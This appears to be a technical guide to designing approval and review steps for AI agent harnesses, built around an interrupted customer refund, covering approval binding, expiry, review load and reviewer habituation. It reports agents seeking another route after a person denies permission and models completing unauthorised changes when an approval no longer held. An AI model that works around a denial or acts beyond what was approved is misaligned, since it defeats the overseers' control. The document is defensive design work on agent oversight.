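Agent frameworks commonly let a person approve, edit or reject an action, and some accept comments, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). These responses suit an action that has not started. When an action may already have happened, the person also has to say whether it did, and the harness has to save that answer before acting on it.

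| Answer | What the harness records | What the next restart does |
|---|---|---|
| It happened | The refund's result, with the service's refund number and the manager's name | Skips the refund and sends the email |
| It did not happen | The first request as ended without effect, the evidence for this, and approval for one new request | Sends the new request, unless the journal shows that an earlier process may have sent it |
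| Send again with this key | Approval to resend the saved request, and the time the key expires | Resends it unchanged before that time; afterwards, asks again |
| Undo | A separate operation with its own key, linked to the refund | Continues the undo and never resends the refund |
| Abandon | A tombstone, with the refund's outcome still marked as unknown | Leaves the job closed |

The harness should offer only the answers that fit the case. This refund has no key, so the harness should not offer "send again with this key". "Undo" requires proof that the refund happened.

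To answer "It did not happen", the manager needs evidence that the harness lacked, such as confirmation from the payment company that it has discarded the request. Checking the same empty list again is not enough. The harness can require the manager to enter the source of the evidence.

Editing the amount doesn't resolve the first request either. If the manager reduces the refund to $120 while the original is still on its way, the customer could receive $270.

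An abandoned job needs a tombstone that blocks the job's effect as well as the tool call. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents look for another way after a person denies permission. If the tombstone blocks only the refund tool, the agent might give the customer $150 in store credit instead. The tombstone should therefore block any payment or credit for item 2 of complaint 2231. The shop still has to check its next statement in case the original refund went through.

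Some frameworks for building agents already separate supplying a tool's result from running the tool again. Genkit's documentation, *Agent interrupts*, describes both. With `respond`, the person's answer becomes the tool's result and the tool does not run, which fits "it happened". With `restart`, the tool runs again, which fits "send again with this key".

Genkit checks either answer against the session's history. A response must match the name and reference of an interrupted request, and a restart must keep the original input. These checks stop a forged or altered answer, but they don't show whether the refund went through. If the manager chooses `restart` for a refund without a key, Genkit could accept the valid answer and pay the customer twice.

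### One action, one use and a time limit

An approval can also cause harm if the harness doesn't record exactly what was approved. Suppose a manager approves the $150 refund and the process dies before the agent sends the request. While the agent is down, the customer writes that a second item was broken too. The restarted agent reads both messages and requests $250, though the manager approved only $150.

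| Time | Event | Approval saved as "refund approved" | Approval saved for the exact request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:50 | The manager approves $150 | Saved | Saved with a hash of the request |
| 1:51 | The process dies before sending anything | Still valid | Still valid |
| 2:10 | The restarted agent requests $250 | The harness sends $250 | The hash does not match, so the harness asks the manager |

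The hash should cover the payment service, order, recipient, amount, currency and key. If the harness sends the saved $150 request unchanged, it doesn't have to ask the person again just because the model reworded a note.

Frameworks differ in how closely they tie an approval to an action. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that LangChain's approval software matches approvals to waiting calls by their position. The OpenHands toolkit for coding agents runs every waiting action once a person confirms. Neither rechecks that the approval still stands when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to the call's identifier and a fingerprint of its arguments.

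Santos-Grueiro also examined 17 security advisories about flaws, since fixed, in three agent products. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script.

Approving the exact arguments may not be enough if what they refer to can change. "Refund the customer's latest order" refers to a different order once the customer buys something else. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested 1,377 actions proposed by real models in four simulated settings. When the person approved the tool, the session or the arguments, effects broader than the person had approved got through in 7.8% of cases. None got through with a wrapper that showed the person the resolved effect and checked it again just before execution.

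The runtime in *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) claims an approval before it sends the request, as the design by Xu and colleagues does. A resend with the original key can continue under that approval, but a new request needs a new approval.

Approvals should also expire, but a time limit can't replace a fresh check. *Approved Too Late* (2026) studied automatic approvals in five simulated systems that adapt to changing conditions. After the same delay, between 5.3% and 48.4% of the decisions would have been different, depending on the system. The shop could let an approval last until the end of the workday and still check, just before sending, that the order and the customer's account have not changed.

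The model can't be relied on to make this check. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval or a fact behind it changed while the agent was working. When nothing alerted the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30 of 36. With a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0. Two smaller models still made 10 and 15 unauthorised changes after a notice, so the service or a gateway in front of it should enforce the check.

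A refusal should include its reason. Xu and colleagues tested agents on 100 tasks under attack. The share completed safely rose from 9% to 37% when blocked agents received structured feedback, and to 55% when they also used the reason to replan.

### How many reviews to expect

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent jobs a day. Interruptions hit 1% of them during a write, and the harness can't resolve a fifth of those. The number of reviews is

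10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 20 a day

At 15 minutes each, they take five hours. These figures are only an illustration, but they show where each mechanism helps.

| Factor | Value | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs interrupted during a write | 1% | Planned restarts that let running calls finish |
| Interrupted writes left unresolved | 20% | Keys, version conditions, journals, and read-backs with a known limit on delay |
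| Time per review | 15 minutes | A complete handover note and a read-only investigation beforehand |

For this company, preventing uncertainty saves far more time than speeding up the reviewers. If keys and better read-backs cut the unresolved share from 20% to 2%, the company has two reviews a day, or half an hour of work. If the share stays at 20%, cutting each review to ten minutes still leaves more than three hours of work a day.

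An average also doesn't show how much review work can arrive in one day. If one outage leaves 200 refunds in doubt, a person would need 50 hours to review them one by one. The harness should group cases with the same cause, because a single statement from the payment service might settle nearly all of them.

Operators should measure the review load directly, since an agent's accuracy predicts it poorly. Wang and colleagues cite two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%.

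### How well people review

The strongest evidence of habitual approval comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Only 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

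Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with that classifier, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. Even so, the decline within a session is a serious concern for any long review queue.

People did better in a study of everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive ones. Another group first set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, but postponing the decision did not make them stricter, and they approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about.

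Habit also seems to build up over longer periods. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined how people review code written by agents. Approval rates rose over time by 9.1 percentage points among 241 reviewers of GitHub Copilot's work and by 3.8 points among 95 reviewers of Devin's. Better code could explain some of the rise, but the paper's analysis of the effort reviewers put into comments points more towards habit.

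For routine permission prompts, human review mostly just moves the error from a machine to a tired person. Reviews of interrupted work are different because a well-designed harness sends far fewer of them, and in each one the reviewer answers a factual question that outside evidence can settle. Approval rates also vary by type of request. Anthropic found that Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans they were shown but only 3% of individual permission requests. However, a plan is not a handover note, and none of these studies tested people on actions with unknown outcomes.

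The reply holds only if the reviewer can learn or decide something that the harness can't. The shop's manager can call the payment company, ask the customer to check their bank account, or accept the risk of losing $150. A reviewer who can do none of these adds only a delay and a formal approval, so the harness should wait for the payment statement instead.

A team can test whether its reviews work. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals, which the software blocks before they take effect. The shop could plant a case in which the payment statement already lists the refund and see whether the manager wrongly answers "it did not happen". *Habituation at the Gate* suggests rotating reviewers and auditing long runs of approvals.

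Careful reviewers can disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), people who labelled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky. An organization should therefore write down what evidence is enough for each answer a reviewer can give.

### When nobody answers

Every review needs a deadline, a reminder and a second person to ask. The harness should not treat silence as approval. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes*, set refusal as the default when software can't complete a required check. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a check that follows this rule. It turned requests for a decision into denials because it had no way to ask the operator.

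Refusing every action would be too strict for work that is safe to repeat. The default should depend on the operation:

| Operation | Default if nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Read-only or naturally idempotent | Repeat it, unless someone else may have changed the same thing |
| Conditional | Resend it with the original version condition |
| Protected by a key | Resend the saved request while the key is valid; after that, look up the outcome |
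| Reversible but not repeatable, such as this shop's refund | Send nothing and compare the next payment statement |
| Irreversible, such as an email | Do not send it again |

The first three defaults apply only if the agent still has permission and attempts left. A missing reply doesn't renew an expired approval or raise the retry limit.

Alerts that the operator has marked as repeatable are an exception, and can go out again after, say, five minutes without an answer.

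The harness should record an unanswered review as "expired, outcome unknown" rather than "abandoned", because nobody has decided to give up on the refund and the shop may still owe the customer $150. The case should stay on a list that someone checks against the payment statement.

An answer can also arrive after the facts have changed. Suppose the manager answers "it did not happen" at 4:00, but the payment service listed the refund at 3:30. The harness should search for the refund once more before acting on the answer. If it finds one, it should keep the manager's answer in the journal, send no money, and show the manager the new evidence.
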